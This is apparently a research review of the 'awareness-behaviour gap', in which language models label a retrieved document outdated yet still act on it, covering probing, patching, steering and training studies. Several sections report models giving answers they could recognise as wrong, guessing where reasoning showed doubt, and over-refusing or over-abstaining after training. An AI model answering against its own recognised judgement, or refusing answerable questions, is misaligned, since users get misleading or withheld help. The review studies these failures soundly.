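*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) found the same with small models. The prompts gave the current value, such as a calendar entry for Room B, and an old note naming Room A. The Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters almost never followed the old note. When the researchers made the note look newer and more plausible, the largest model followed it every time at the strongest setting. The researchers confirmed separately that the larger models could read the dates. The models followed the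 note because it appeared current, so they were acting on a mistaken judgement and showed no awareness-behaviour gap.

The newest models in STALE date from early 2026, and stronger ones may do better. Related evidence suggests that at least some later models still had difficulty noticing unspoken changes. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tests whether models notice when a user's new message implicitly conflicts with the earlier conversation. On average, the 16 models tested identified the conflict in their replies only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 28% of the time, and it detected 40% of the conflicts when asked to classify the message instead of replying to it.

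The 12-point difference resembles the gap in STALE, since the model did better when asked to look for a problem. But the reply test measures only whether the model mentions the conflict, not whether it then acts on outdated information. Two messages can also conflict without the older one being outdated.

### Assistants in everyday use

Reports on deployed assistants confirm that they use outdated information, but give little evidence of whether the model recognised it as outdated. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists known problems with a Google feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's emails, photos and past chats. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left, because it may not have information about the divorce.

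Another problem on Google's list comes closer to an awareness-behaviour gap. A user explicitly corrects Gemini, saying they don't usually eat steak, and a week later it recommends a steakhouse. Venkatachary says only that the model sometimes misses corrections. The system may have failed to store or retrieve this one, or the model may have seen it and recommended the steakhouse anyway.

In a more costly case, Amazon says that one of several recent outages in its online shop involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports a dispute about how much AI contributed to the outages overall. According to the Financial Times, an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon blames a user error that its systems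 allowed to spread too widely. It doesn't say in its statement whether the tool identified the wiki as outdated or warned the engineer about it.

Tests of commercial memory products have a similar limitation. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem on facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. It measured whether the outdated fact came back, but not whether the model recognised it as outdated. One result still looks like an awareness-behaviour gap in the software around the model. Graphiti marks a replaced fact as invalid when it stores the new one, but its default search does not use the mark.

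## What happens inside the model

When Llama-3.1-8B repeated medical advice that it had labelled superseded in another prompt, the answer alone didn't show why. While answering, the model may not have recognised that the document was old. It may have recognised this without any effect on the answer. Or the recognition may have affected the answer, but too little to outweigh the document's influence.

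The best evidence from the model's internal states supports the last explanation, but it comes from prompts that contain both an old and a new value. Nobody has yet run the test that would show whether the explanation also holds for a single outdated document.

### Reading and changing a model's states

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its state, and revises that list at each layer (Llama-3.1-70B has 80). Attention adds information from the states of earlier tokens to each token's state, weighting some more than others. Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so once the model has processed the word "Thursday", a later correction cannot change the states at that word and can only affect those of the words that follow.

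A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal states. They often report its performance as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A high AUROC does not show that the model itself uses the information the probe detects.

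Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on an internal state by copying that state from one run into another. The prompts for the two runs usually differ in a single detail. Steering instead adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a state. The direction might be the average difference between the states for current and outdated statements.

Researchers often measure the effect in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If the gap between two answers' logits shifts by *x*, the odds between them change by a factor of *e^x*.

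### When a date does change the answer

Ahmed and colleagues also patched the states of Qwen-72B and Llama-70B in their experiment with question dates. They paired prompts containing the same old recommendation, one dated when the advice was valid and one dated later, and copied the states at the earlier date into the run with the later date. This moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen and 7.82 in Llama, where the odds of that answer rose about 2,500-fold. As a control, they copied the states around the document's own year, which was the same in both prompts, and the preference moved by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits.

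The large numbers provide little evidence about how the model uses the date. The team made the swap at the first layer, and the prompts differed only in the date, so the swap was almost the same as retyping the date. Retyping it shifted the preference by 23.07 and 7.78 logits, practically the same amounts as the swap did. This match confirms that the method works.

The date starts to influence the answer in the middle or later layers, where its effect reaches the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer. Most of the effect reaches that token within about eight layers. In Llama, the effect there was 1.21 logits at layer 31 and 5.86 at layer 39, or 75% of the total. In Qwen, it was 3.66 logits at layer 55 and reached 80% of the total by layer 63. Attention accounts for most of the effect at first.

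Each layer has dozens of attention heads, units that work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. Ahmed and colleagues used 10 items to pick the heads with the most influence and another 10 items to test those heads. Eight of the ten heads in Qwen and seven of the fifteen in Llama passed.

The team then tested the same heads on two tasks without documents, comparing two dates and deciding whether a number passes a threshold. Llama's heads at layer 39 carried 39% of the total effect in the task with old advice, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number task. Qwen's heads at layer 55 were more specific to dates, carrying 8%, 6% and 1% respectively. Neither model showed signs of a dedicated detector for outdated information, and Llama seems to check whether advice has expired much as it compares any two numbers.

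These results describe the models when they succeed, because the experiment used only items where the date already changed the answer (20 per model). It therefore cannot show where inside a model recognising that information is outdated fails to affect the answer.

### Failed attempts to restore the current answer

Ahmed and colleagues studied failures in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. They used a probe on each model's internal states to predict whether the model would give the current answer without the document. On medical questions, the probe had an AUROC of 63% for Qwen and 67% for Llama, compared with 41% and 55% for a classifier that used only the text. On legal questions, Qwen's probe scored 32%, which is worse than guessing. The states therefore held at most a modest amount of information about the answer the model would have given without the document.

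The team then tried to steer Qwen back to the right answer on questions where an outdated document had misled it. They steered along the average difference between the model's internal states for current and superseded statements, and tested this direction on 14 medical and 14 legal failures that they had not used to find it. At best, steering corrected two of the medical answers and one of the legal ones, no better than random directions of the same size. Stronger steering changed 11 of the medical outputs and 12 of the legal ones, so the method could alter what the model wrote.

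Patching, which replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with the state from a run without the document, did little better. Qwen then preferred the current answer in 1 of 39 failures and Llama in 2 of 37. Changing the state at one position may not have been enough, because the outdated document was still in the prompt and the model could draw on it again for every word of its answer.

Ahmed and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer favoured the current answer by treating that layer as if it were the last. The outdated document had almost no effect on this preference in the first half of Qwen's layers and a much larger effect in the second half. Llama showed a similar pattern, but its earlier layers did not consistently favour the current answer. This weakens the suggestion that the right answer forms in early layers and is overridden in later ones.

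The late shift also barely varies with the failure rate. The poisoning rate more than doubled in both models between the neutral prompt and the most forceful one, but the size of the shift varied by only 5% in Llama and 16% in Qwen across the four prompts the team compared. This measurement therefore mostly fails to capture what the follow instruction changes inside the model.

### Old values that outweigh the new one

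*When Context Changes* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can contain the right information and still give the old answer. Guo, Fang and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user changes a preference several times, such as from visual learning to reading, and asked models for the current one. They then trained a probe on the models' internal state just before the answer to pick the current preference from 21 candidates.

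When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old preference, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 3% to 6%, about the same as guessing among 21 options. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a weaker effect across 14 models. When a model wrongly answered a question about pairings given in its prompt, a probe found the right pairing about 20 percentage points more often than chance.

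Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention. For each attention head, they added up the attention that the answer position gave to old values and to the current one, and calculated

old-value share = attention to old values / (attention to old values + attention to current value)

In Qwen, this share was 19 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers, after adjusting for the length of the prompt.

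In a simplified one-layer model, old values can together be more likely to be copied than the current value, even when each is less likely on its own. The probability of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value gets twice as much attention as each old one, the model copies it with probability 2/3 when there is one old value, but only 2/7, or about 29%, when there are five. The current value is still more likely to be copied than any single old value. This would help explain why accuracy falls as earlier entries accumulate in the interference tests.

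To test what caused the errors, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and renamed the earlier entries so that they no longer concerned the same variable. Qwen then answered correctly. The team copied parts of the successful runs back into the failed ones, including the "keys", the numbers that help determine how much attention a token receives. Copying the keys of the old values closed 49% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, while copying the keys of the current value made the error worse. The errors evidently came from the old entries competing with the current value, not from a weakness in the current value itself.

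The team also corrected errors by raising attention to the current value and lowering it to the old ones. In five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, this fixed 2,558 of 2,848 old-value errors (90%) and kept at least 98% of each model's correct answers. A less flexible version fixed only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. In both versions, a separate program identified the current value and specified where to direct attention. The result shows that attention to old values causes errors, but not that the model itself had identified them as old.

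### How a corrected value reaches the answer

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested what happens when the prompt explicitly corrects a statement. A typical context reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday" as the next word after "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so "Thursday" appeared just as often but was never the day of the meeting.

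The pull of the old value is

log(P(Thursday) / P(Monday)) with the corrected statement − the same quantity in the control

Over 200 contexts of this kind, the pull was positive in eight of nine models, ranging from 0.56 to 2.26 nats (units of the natural logarithm). That multiplies the odds of the old value by between 1.8 and 9.6. A model that says "Thursday" 1% of the time in the control would say it about 2% to 9% of the time after the correction. The pull is measured only relative to the control, so a model with a strong pull can still nearly always answer "Monday". The measure therefore doesn't establish Ding's claim that these models "still prefer" the old value.

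Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the exception and moved away from the corrected value by 2.23 nats. Seven of the nine models were base models, which lack the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the pull may differ in the assistants people use.

To find out how the old value reached the answer, Ding blocked attention between chosen positions. In one test, the answer could not attend to the overridden statement, and in another, no later position could. The table shows how much of the pull remained, with a negative figure meaning it reversed.

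| Model | Answer blocked | All later positions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 110% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 164% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 134% | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 208% | −3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 112% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | −20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 113% |

In the first five models, the old value could reach the answer without a direct route, by travelling through the text in between, including the correction itself. When the model processes "Correction: The meeting is on Monday", its internal states for those words take in information from the previous sentence, including "Thursday". When the model then uses the correction to find "Monday", it also picks up some of the information about "Thursday". The correction still helps on balance, since blocking the answer's access to it increased the old value's pull in all nine models.

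Llama-3.1-70B also drew on the old statement directly. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are harder to explain. Blocking the answer's access to the old statement removed most of the statement's influence, but blocking access from every later position, which should also cut off the answer, left that influence intact.

A warning before the old statement didn't remove the statement's influence either. Ding replaced the states at "The meeting is on Thursday" with states from a context where the word "Mistake:" came first. Contrary to Ding's prediction, 72% to 108% of the pull toward the old value remained in the eight models that had such a pull. The templates are simple and artificial, but the results show that marking information as wrong and removing its influence are separate steps in these models.

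### Hazards that a probe finds and the model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between internal information and output, although they did not study outdated documents. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%), while a probe on its internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

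That subtraction compares two different quantities. One is the share of hazards the model flagged, and the other is how often the probe ranks a hazardous case above a harmless one. The 45.1% is also too low, because the team graded replies by searching for keywords and missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A broader search raised the figure to 72.9%.

The probe may also have learned cues that are easier to detect than medical hazard. A doctor on the team wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell cases written for the study from real messages would have an AUROC of (1 + 132/144 − 68/256) / 2, or 83%. The probe already scored 96% on the first layer it used, where the model had done little processing, which suggests that much of the probe's success came from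 wording and style.

Basu and colleagues then tested methods for using the internal information to improve answers. One method required a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computations through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can strengthen or weaken. The table shows the best setting for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
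| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Amplifying features linked to hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing layer 22 towards successful cases (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing layer 23, where the probe did best (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last method did best, but it fixed less than a quarter of the misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses and introduced five new ones. Some of the corrections may only be changes of wording, because the model would have had 40 fewer misses before any repair under the broader keyword search.

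Attempts to repair errors often fail in this kind of research. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's states at the first step of its reasoning predicted whether the reasoning would succeed, with an AUROC of 79%. Patching and steering did not fix the errors, and the paper calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

Changing the model's written reasoning can work much better than steering its internal states. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases, the model correctly said, in response to a separate prompt, that a wall blocked its path, but still chose to walk into it. Steering its internal states towards a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, exactly as often as steering them in a random direction.

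But when the team added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was right, the model switched to it in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on how settled its original choice was. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases. If the same holds for outdated documents, a model that writes "this guideline has expired" in its reasoning is much more likely to act on that judgement than one that represents it only in its internal states.

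### Which explanation fits

In the medical experiment, Llama may never have judged the documents outdated when it was simply answering. No study has checked whether the judgement behind its labels also occurs then. One way to check would be to train a probe to predict the "superseded" label in the labelling prompt, then apply the probe in the answering prompt. The probe would have to separate old documents from current ones, which Llama often failed to do in its own labels.

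Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models that read an old and a new conversation about a user, followed by a question. The models attended clearly from the question to both conversations, but much more weakly from the new conversation to the old one. When a model processes the new remark about the broken leg, it may therefore not connect it to the earlier one about cycling, and may only compare the two once a question arrives. The analysis is correlational and covers at most 20 cases per group, and a weak attention link can still carry important information.

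The claim that models recognise information as outdated but don't use that judgement rests mostly on failed attempts to correct their behaviour, which are poor evidence for it. Steering can fail because it uses the wrong direction or layer, or because it affects too few tokens. Okcu and colleagues make the same point about their own results. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, changing attention corrected most old-value errors, so the failure of one method doesn't show that the model can't use the information.

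When a prompt contains both an old and a new value, the best explanation for errors is that the old value outweighs the new one. Guo and colleagues found that the model's states still contained the current value when it answered wrongly. They identified competition from old entries as a cause, and fixed most errors by changing the balance. Ding's results also fit this explanation, since the old value keeps some influence after a correction but does not necessarily decide the answer. It would also explain the order effects in HoH, where moving a passage changed many answers.

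This explanation may not apply to a single outdated document. In the medical experiment, the document conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and the prompt contained no current passage that could receive more attention. The instruction to follow the document could have increased the document's influence, or the model could have obeyed the instruction without judging how old the document was.

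These internal studies also cover only models whose weights are public. Stronger models still make related mistakes. In Guo and colleagues' hardest test, a log of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both were always right when the prompt stated the current state directly. But nobody has published internal measurements that would show whether their errors have the same cause as those in the models studied internally.

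### Whether a readable signal is awareness

Finding information in a model with a probe does not by itself show that the model is aware of it. If a prompt contains a document from 2008 and a question from 2026, a simple program could subtract the dates and flag the document as old, but nobody would say the prompt was aware of the document's age. Similarly, a probe may combine information that the model holds separately and produce a judgement that the model never made.

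A stricter standard would require the signal to identify outdated documents in fields that the probe was not trained on. It would also require that changing the signal changes the label the model gives when asked about the document. If the same change did not affect the model's answer, researchers would have found an awareness-behaviour gap inside the model. None of these studies includes these tests. Ahmed and colleagues changed the state at a date, and Guo and colleagues' probe identified a preference. The model's own label therefore remains the more direct measure of outdated awareness, even though it comes from a separate prompt and can be wrong.

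## Whether further training closes the gap

After comparing models' awareness of outdated information with their harmful answers in HoH, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that "further alignment might be needed" to stop models from using information they recognise as outdated. Ahmed and colleagues call for models trained to reason about when a document applies. Neither group trained a model to test its suggestion.

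A direct test would train a model on outdated evidence and measure its labels and its answers before and after training. The test would also need current documents, because a model that learned to distrust every document would repeat fewer outdated claims but lose the benefit of retrieval.

Several studies train models in related skills, such as choosing between a document and what the model learned earlier, or taking back a wrong answer. In some of them, training narrows a gap between what a model says when asked and what it does. But none measures both how a model labels outdated documents and how it answers when given them, so their relevance here is inferred.

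### Whether post-training causes the failure

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions, might also teach the model to defer to any document in its prompt. If so, the obvious remedy would be to change post-training.

Ahmed and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, but the results were inconclusive. On 36 questions that the models answered correctly unaided in all four conditions, outdated documents overturned 56% of the answers in one version of Qwen and 47% in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). The figures for Llama were 61% and 39% (p = 0.02), but that difference was reversed on the original set of questions. Because the direction of the effect depends on the choice of questions, it can't show whether post-training creates the problem, and they draw no conclusion from it.

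### Training models to follow their documents

A more direct approach is to train a model on cases where a document conflicts with the answer the model would give unaided. *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) aimed to train the model to give the answer in the prompt's documents if any of them contains one, even if it would have answered differently unaided, and to ignore them all if none does.

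One example in the training data is about the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. Without the documents, the model answers "Joe Biden", but one of them reports that he has left the race and that Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, so the right reply is "Kamala Harris". The training data also includes two wrong replies: "Joe Biden", which ignores the document, and "Mark Kelly", whom the document mentions only as a possible running mate.

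The team first trained each model on the right replies. It then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights using pairs of replies, making the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Test set and model | Followed the conflicting document | Kept its own answer when documents were irrelevant |
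|---|---|---|
| General questions, Baichuan2-7B | 44% → 81% | 10% → 39% |
| General questions, Llama2-13B | 53% → 76% | 12% → 45% |
| Medical questions, Baichuan2-7B | 59% → 96% | 11% → 24% |
| Medical questions, Llama2-13B | 61% → 87% | 8% → 21% |

Both skills improved, but this training could easily make outdated documents more harmful. Zhang and colleagues wanted models to follow a conflicting document "regardless of correctness", and many of their documents contained answers that GPT-4 had made up. On one test set where every conflicting answer was made up, Baichuan repeated that answer on 93.5% of questions after training, up from 65%.

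In the reverse of the election example, a newer model already gives Harris as the 2024 candidate, but the system retrieves a June 2024 article that names Biden. The same training would teach the model to give the outdated answer, "Joe Biden".

Further training may also weaken a defence that models already have. Before training, the more confident Baichuan was in its unaided answer, the less likely it was to follow a document. Training made this link much weaker. That helps when the unaided answer is wrong, but in the medical poisoning test the unaided answer was right.

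Preference training can also teach a model patterns that nobody intended. In an early version of the data, the preferred replies were often longer than the rejected ones. Baichuan learned to favour long replies, which mostly came from its unaided answers, so it followed the conflicting document only 54% of the time. Data that paired a long warning about an old document with a short outdated answer could have the same flaw.

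The method could teach a model when to trust a document if the training data included dates. In Ahmed and colleagues' 50 reversals, the same document appears with a question date before the advice expired and with one after. A trainer could mark the old answer as preferred at the earlier date and the current answer as preferred at the later date, so that neither trusting nor rejecting every document would work. Ahmed and colleagues list methods from 2026 that balance sources, signal conflicts or adapt the retrieved text, but they describe their own question, whether trust depends on a document still being valid, as more specific.

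### The cost of rejecting every flagged document

Training could also teach the model to ignore any document it labels superseded. Llama-3.1-8B would then ignore many current documents too, because it gave that label to 39 of the 87 current medical documents as well as to all 87 outdated ones.

The published counts allow an estimate of the downside. With the forceful prompt that told it to follow the document, Llama answered 86 of 87 questions correctly when the document was current. When the document was outdated, it kept only 19 of its 56 correct answers. The table compares these results with two ways of handling the documents Llama flagged. The comparison is based on the assumptions that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer and that training doesn't change the labels.

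| What Llama does with flagged documents | 87 current documents | 87 outdated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt as before | 86 correct | 19 correct |
| Falls back on its unaided answer | about 72 correct | 56 correct |
| Replies "Unsure" | about 47 correct, 39 unsure | 87 unsure |

The figure of 72 comes from the 32 wrong answers that the current documents had corrected. If the false alarms were spread evenly across the questions, Llama would lose 39/87 of these corrections, or about 14. It would lose none if it flagged only documents that had not corrected an answer, and all 32 if it flagged every document that had.

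Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many documents are outdated. Ignoring flagged documents saves 37 answers for every 87 outdated documents and loses about 14 for every 87 current ones. If *s* is the share of outdated documents, the two effects balance when

37*s* = 14.3(1 − *s*)

which gives *s* = 28%. If only one document in ten were outdated, then over 1,000 questions the policy would save about 43 answers and lose about 148.

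Replying "Unsure" has a higher threshold. It would raise the HoH score only if more than about 44% of the documents were outdated. This estimate counts all of Llama's failures as harmful, although the judge classed a few as unclear.

The threshold depends heavily on how accurate the labels are. If Qwen2.5-7B ignored every document it did not label current, the same calculation would put its threshold at only about 1%. Training Llama to act on its labels would therefore be a poor idea unless training also made the labels more accurate.

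### Rewards that discourage "unsure"

Training models to abstain when they have no reliable evidence could help, but common training methods can encourage guessing instead. Suppose a model guesses correctly with probability *p*. If training gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess scores *p* on average and "Unsure" scores zero, so guessing is always the better choice. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in HoH, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which beats "Unsure" only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

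*AbstentionBench* offers some evidence that the type of training matters. It tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example replies and then on preferences improved abstention in most situations, but the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made it worse.

The benchmark also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Reasoning training reduced their rate of appropriate abstention by an average of 24%. When one of these models, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish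 unsolvable problems from solvable ones but often fail to abstain.

These results resemble an awareness-behaviour gap. The model writes down its doubts just before answering, so a failure to reach a judgement can't explain the results. But the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The results also show a side effect of training for correct answers, so they don't rule out better results from training that explicitly rewards abstention.

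Training a model to abstain can teach it to say "Unsure" too often. In AbstentionBench, models that abstained were usually right to do so. A system prompt describing situations that call for abstention made them abstain more often, and their abstentions were still nearly as likely to be justified. In the memory test, however, encouraging Qwen to answer "UNKNOWN" eliminated most of its correct answers.

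AbstentionBench's "stale" category contains questions about events after a model's training. It doesn't test how models handle outdated documents, because its prompts don't include any. One set, FreshQA, includes questions whose answers have changed since the training data ended, so the model should admit that it may not have the current answer. Models that were more accurate on FreshQA tended to abstain less often when they should have abstained.

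Training on such questions would make a model rely less on what it learned earlier. When the prompt contains an outdated document, the model needs to rely less on the document instead, and lower confidence in its own answer might even make it follow the document more readily. Abstention training would help here only if it included examples where a plausible old document is the only evidence.

### Acting on correct reasoning

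Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied whether a model acts on reasoning it has just written. They used a game called a multi-armed bandit, in which the model chooses among, for example, ten buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

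A standard method for this game is the upper confidence bound (UCB). It scores each button by adding a bonus to the button's average reward so far. The bonus is large for buttons the player has rarely pressed and shrinks with each press. The player always presses the button with the highest score.

The team asked Gemma2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. When it did, it still pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. This is clearer evidence of a gap than a label from a separate prompt, because the correct reasoning was part of the text that led to the action.

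Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote their reasoning and then pressed a button, and training made the reasoning and actions that earned more reward more likely. After training, both models came closer to the reward that ideal play would earn. The share of the ten buttons that the smaller model tried also rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding an extra reward for pressing a new button raised that share from 50% to 70%.

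The paper's claim that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing goes further than its main results. The team measured the gap in the 27B model and trained only the two smaller ones. The trained models clearly played better, but that could be because they reasoned better, acted on their reasoning more often, or both.

A trained model that did not reason in writing performed barely as well as an untrained one that did. When a document is outdated, having a model write its verdict on the document before answering might therefore matter as much as the training.

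Every press in the bandit game also produces an immediate reward, an advantage that most questions about documents lack. To train a model on outdated evidence in the same way, someone would have to supply verified answers. HoH's 96,124 questions could provide them, but the model might simply memorise the new facts. Schmied and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by drawing from a pool of 512 bandits. A study of outdated documents would need to test the model on facts, and preferably whole fields, that it had not seen in training.

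### Deciding whether to check before answering

Ordinary questions don't include an instruction to check anything, so training could instead teach a model to decide when a check is needed. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, tried this with a benchmark of more than 15,000 faulty science questions. In one, Jake holds 561 club cards from a collection of decks that had only 543. GPT-4 did the arithmetic and answered 93 without pointing out the contradiction.

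Qwen2.5-72B answered yes for 95% of the questions when asked whether each had a fault, but pointed out the fault in only 10.8% when simply asked to answer them. A hint that there might be a problem raised this rate to 40.1%.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as Llama's perfect score on outdated documents, because every question in the test was faulty. Ahn and colleagues don't report how often Qwen found faults in sound questions under the same prompt.

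One analysis covered 646 cases where GPT-4 recognised a fault in a question when asked but answered anyway. In about 35% of them, it went straight to the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense. A preference for sounding helpful explained only about 12%. Training a model to put less weight on sounding helpful might therefore leave most of these errors in place.

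The remedy is to train Qwen to begin every reply with a marker that commits it to either diagnosing the question or answering it. Each training question appears twice, once with the diagnosis marker and Qwen's own diagnosis, and once with the answer marker and Qwen's ordinary answer. Training a model on its own outputs is called self-distillation.

After training, Qwen pointed out the fault in 67.8% of questions without a hint. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, hardly changed (34.2% before and 33.9% after). A version trained instead on GPT-4's diagnoses and answers reached only 42.7% on the faulty questions.

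The improvement is large, but some of it may come from the model diagnosing more often regardless of the question. Every training question appears with both markers, so the data doesn't show which marker suits which question. The diagnosis version has a weight of 1 and the answer version a weight of 0.6. A model that learned only from these weights would do best by choosing the diagnosis marker for 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, of training questions.

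The version trained on GPT-4's outputs could distinguish faulty questions from sound ones to some extent. It chose the diagnosis marker for 54% of the faulty questions, compared with 32% of the sound questions about causes and 20% of the GPQA questions. It therefore often chose the marker when the question was sound. It gave a diagnosis instead of an answer to 13% of the sound questions about causes, but to none of the GPQA questions.

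This approach suits outdated documents better than most because it makes the model judge a document without being asked. It would need two changes. The training data would have to include both current and outdated documents, so that the model learned when doubt is justified. The model would also have to give current advice after identifying a document as outdated, because someone who asks about preventing fractures needs that advice as well as a warning about the old guideline.

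### Safe questions with bad evidence

*SDGO* (2025) reports a similar gap with dangerous requests, where models are better at judging whether content is harmful than at writing safe answers. Its method uses reinforcement learning to reward a model when its answers agree with its own judgement of harm, without extra human labels or a second model. According to the paper, this made models more resistant to attacks, including unfamiliar kinds, while keeping them helpful.

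Other methods do not change the model's weights. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) uses explicit signals to guide the model while it writes. *Self-Guard* (2026) measures awareness of a risk separately from safe behaviour, and narrows the gap between them by strengthening a safety-related direction in the model's internal states. These results show that a gap of this kind can shrink, but only SDGO provides evidence about training.

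Refusing unsafe requests would not by itself prevent most of the harm from outdated documents. Nothing in the question "How can I prevent fractures?" would lead a model to refuse, and the old advice to take vitamin D with calcium doesn't look dangerous either. The model can detect the problem only by comparing the advice with later guidance. Refusing would also be the wrong response whenever the model could give the current advice. Training it to refuse more medical questions would mostly deprive people of good answers.

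SDGO's consistency reward might transfer better than refusal does. A trainer could reward a model when its answer agrees with its own label for the document, but this is only useful if the label is right. Llama could earn the reward by ignoring current documents it wrongly labels superseded, or by labelling every document current and following them all.

SDGO also reports that training the model on a few labelled examples of harmful content made its own answers even safer, so an improvement in judgement carried over to behaviour. If the same happened with documents, training on a modest number of verified "current" and "superseded" labels could improve the model's answers too.

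### Taking back a wrong answer

Training can also target what a model does just after it makes a mistake. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They then put one of the model's own wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, at the start of its reply and let it continue. They used only answers that the model could identify as wrong in a separate prompt, for example by giving Clinton's real birthplace.

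Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that labelled the medical documents, took back only 26% of these wrong answers. Yang and Jia then trained it to add "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones.

They report precision and recall, but the number of mistaken retractions is easier to interpret. It can be calculated from their figures, which correspond to whole numbers if half of the answers in the test are right and half are wrong. One set of questions is about people's professions and birthplaces, and the other is about the children of little-known parents.

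| | Professions and birthplaces | Children of little-known parents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers taken back, before training | 155 of 601 (26%) | 61 of 413 (15%) |
| Wrong answers taken back, after training | 508 of 601 (85%) | 373 of 413 (90%) |
| Right answers taken back, before training | 17 of 601 (3%) | 18 of 413 (4%) |
| Right answers taken back, after training | 142 of 601 (24%) | 42 of 413 (10%) |

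The training worked well overall, but on the first set it made Llama reject nearly a quarter of its correct answers, which is the same kind of error as labelling a current document outdated. The test questions also closely resembled the training questions, so the benefit might be smaller on unfamiliar topics.

Yang and Jia also investigated why models stand by answers they can identify as wrong. They trained a probe on separate questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then applied it to the model's internal states just after it had given an answer. The probe was poor at detecting which answers were wrong but much better at predicting which ones the model would take back. They then shifted the states along the direction that separates right from wrong answers. Shifting them towards "wrong" made the models take back more than 70% of their answers, while shifting them towards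 "right" almost stopped retractions.

The best explanation is that the model, while answering, often treats its wrong answer as correct, even though it can recognise the error when asked separately. After training, the probe's signal matched the truth more closely, so training seems to have improved the model's judgement while it was answering.

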